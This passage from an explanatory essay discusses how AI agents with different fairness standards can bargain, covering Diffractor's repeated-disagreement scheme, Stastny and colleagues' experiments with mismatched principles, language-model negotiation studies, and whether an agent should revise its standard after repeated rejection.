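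In this example, one extra round is enough. In general, Diffractor expects the disagreement point to approach the Pareto frontier quickly, so that players who stop after ten rounds lose very little, but there is no proof of this. It is also unclear what the disagreement point should be with more than two players, because it is unclear how several opponents should cap each other's payoffs.

A critic objected that one obstinate player could still threaten to destroy everything over the last small slice. Diffractor answered that a failure in the third round would only return the players to that round's disagreement point, which is already close to the frontier. In the example, if one player insists on (9, 5) after the first round, the other gets 5 whether they accept or refuse. The other player can therefore refuse without losing anything, which leaves the obstinate one with 5 instead of 7.

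This answer assumes that the earlier agreement still binds the obstinate player. Someone who expects to do well by threatening (0, 0) has a reason not to agree to (5, 5) in the first place. Diffractor conceded that a bargainer may always meet such an opponent, and can only make sure the opponent gains nothing from it. The plan also assumes that everyone accepts the ROSE solution, so it doesn't help Ann and Ben choose between their standards.

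### Agents that learn separately

Stastny and colleagues compared agents that had trained together with agents that had trained apart and then met, to test what happens when agents develop their standards independently. Some agents were given no principle of fairness and used a method called LOLA, in which a learner considers how its behavior will affect what the other agent learns.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents from separate training runs cooperated with each other. In the repeated concert game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), LOLA agents that had trained together reached efficient outcomes, but different pairs settled on different ones, so agents from different runs often failed to coordinate.

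The other agents followed principles chosen by the researchers. The table shows how well these agents cooperated in the coin-collecting game, where the outcome with the largest total favors one player. A score of 1 means a pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two principles, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

| First agent's principle | Second aims for the largest total | Second limits inequality | Second accepts either |
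|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Limited inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Cooperation almost collapsed in one mismatched pairing, which scored 0.12, but the reverse pairing scored 0.92. This is probably because a mismatch does harm only when each agent claims more than the other will allow. If the disadvantaged player takes extra coins to reduce inequality, a partner who aims for the largest total punishes it. If the principles are swapped, the disadvantaged player never takes extra coins, though the favored player would tolerate it.

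Making one agent flexible raised the score of the worst pairing from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was. But there is a limit to what an agent can gain this way without becoming exploitable. Suppose each agent's policy is in equilibrium with a partner that shares its principle. When two mismatched agents meet, neither can get more than it would get under the other's principle. If it could, it would also have gained by deviating in a pair that followed the other's principle, and that pair would not have been in equilibrium. (Stastny and colleagues state a stricter limit, but their argument supports only this one.)

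In the concert game, suppose the first player insists on Bach and the second on Stravinsky. The limit is then 2 for the first player and 1 for the second, the same as if each had given in. This is also the most that Armstrong's rule would allow them, since each gets what the other considers fair. The actual result can be much worse, because if both punish every departure from their own principle forever, neither gets more than its floor payoff.

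These results are early and come from small neural networks that knew each other's payoffs. The researchers discarded some runs of the concert game in which agents meant to maximize the total payoff settled on the equal outcome. The researchers suggest that future agents might discuss which principles to adopt, for example by choosing among the requirements behind different bargaining solutions.

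### Language models as bargainers

More recent experiments use language models, which might share a sense of fairness because they learned from much of the same human writing. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) reports on ultimatum games in which six models took on fair, greedy or selfless beliefs. Pairs of fair players always reached agreement, compared with about 94% of greedy pairs. But greedy proposers using GPT-4o also reached agreement with every fair responder.

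The fair pairs had little to disagree about, because both sides had the same kind of belief about a simple division. Ann and Ben would both count as fair in this experiment, but they disagree about what fairness requires.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tests models from different companies in supply-chain negotiations with private information. When two copies of GPT-5.2 negotiated, the buyer got 37.9% of the surplus. When GPT-5.2 bought from other companies' models, it got 54.7%. Two copies of Gemini-3-Pro split the surplus almost evenly, but Gemini-3-Pro got 66.7% when it bought from the other models. Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% when it sold to the other models.

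If all the models had applied one standard, the buyer's share would not have depended so heavily on which models were negotiating. Two copies of a model can consistently divide a surplus in a way that models from another company don't. These shares aren't direct evidence about fairness, though, because a seller that doesn't know what the buyer would pay may guess wrong and accept a poor price.

### Should repeated rejection change an agent's mind?

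An agent whose demands keep failing might conclude that its standard is unusual and adopt a more common one. Suppose Ann follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and deals with many partners in Ben's position. Some claim 5 dollars, as Ben does, while the others share her standard and claim 3.33. She can keep claiming 6.67 or switch to 5.

Switching helps her with partners like Ben and costs her up to 1.67 dollars with those who would have given her more. How much it helps depends on how both sides handle disagreement.

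| How both sides resist | Ann gets from Ben if she claims 6.67 | If she claims 5 | Switching is sure to pay if partners like Ben exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| They reject every unfair deal | 0 | 5.00 | 25% |
| Caps with a slope of 0.5 | 3.33 | 5.00 | 50% |
| Caps with a slope of 0.1 | 4.81 | 5.00 | 90% |
| Caps with a slope of 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | Never |

Gentle penalties keep the losses from disagreement small, so bargainers have little reason to adopt a shared standard. With a slope of 0.1, Ann loses only 19 cents by clashing with Ben, so two standards can coexist unless nine tenths of partners hold the same one. If both sides always refused unfair deals, they would lose far more until they converged, but they would also have a much stronger reason to converge. A shared standard is also worth more than Ann's own gain from switching, because at a slope of 0.1 her switch raises Ben's payoff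 from $3.15 to $5.

The danger is that someone will reject Ann's demands to change her mind about what is fair. Yudkowsky warned against letting the list of acceptable deals depend on the other agent in a way that rewards skewed claims. In the same discussion, one commenter argued that agents who adjust their idea of fairness to match others' are trivially exploitable. Another replied that this depends on how they adjust. For example, an agent might raise its claim against partners who give in but never lower it when that would harm the agent.

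Ann is easy to manipulate if she learns from a single partner. With a slope of 0.1, Ben gives up about 19 cents per deal by holding out for 5 dollars instead of accepting her standard. Once she switches to his standard, he gains 1.67 dollars per deal, enough to cover nine deals of holding out. If both sides always reject unfair deals, holding out costs him 3.33 dollars each time, which takes two deals on his terms to recover.

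Ann is safer if she adjusts her standard only to the whole population, because one partner then has little influence on it. Yudkowsky's argument about pushovers also concerns the mix of agents one might meet. Ann can estimate this mix even if she can't read her partners' code. When she demands 6.67 dollars, a partner like Ben who uses the reduced-probability rule refuses about a quarter of the time, while a partner who shares her standard always accepts. If a fifth of these demands are refused, about four fifths of her partners are probably like Ben.

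A powerful opponent could still distort the estimate by sending many programs that all claim 5 dollars. Ann can guard against this by counting the people behind the programs rather than the programs. She can also rely on deals made before anyone knew she would learn from them, though old records may no longer describe the partners she meets.
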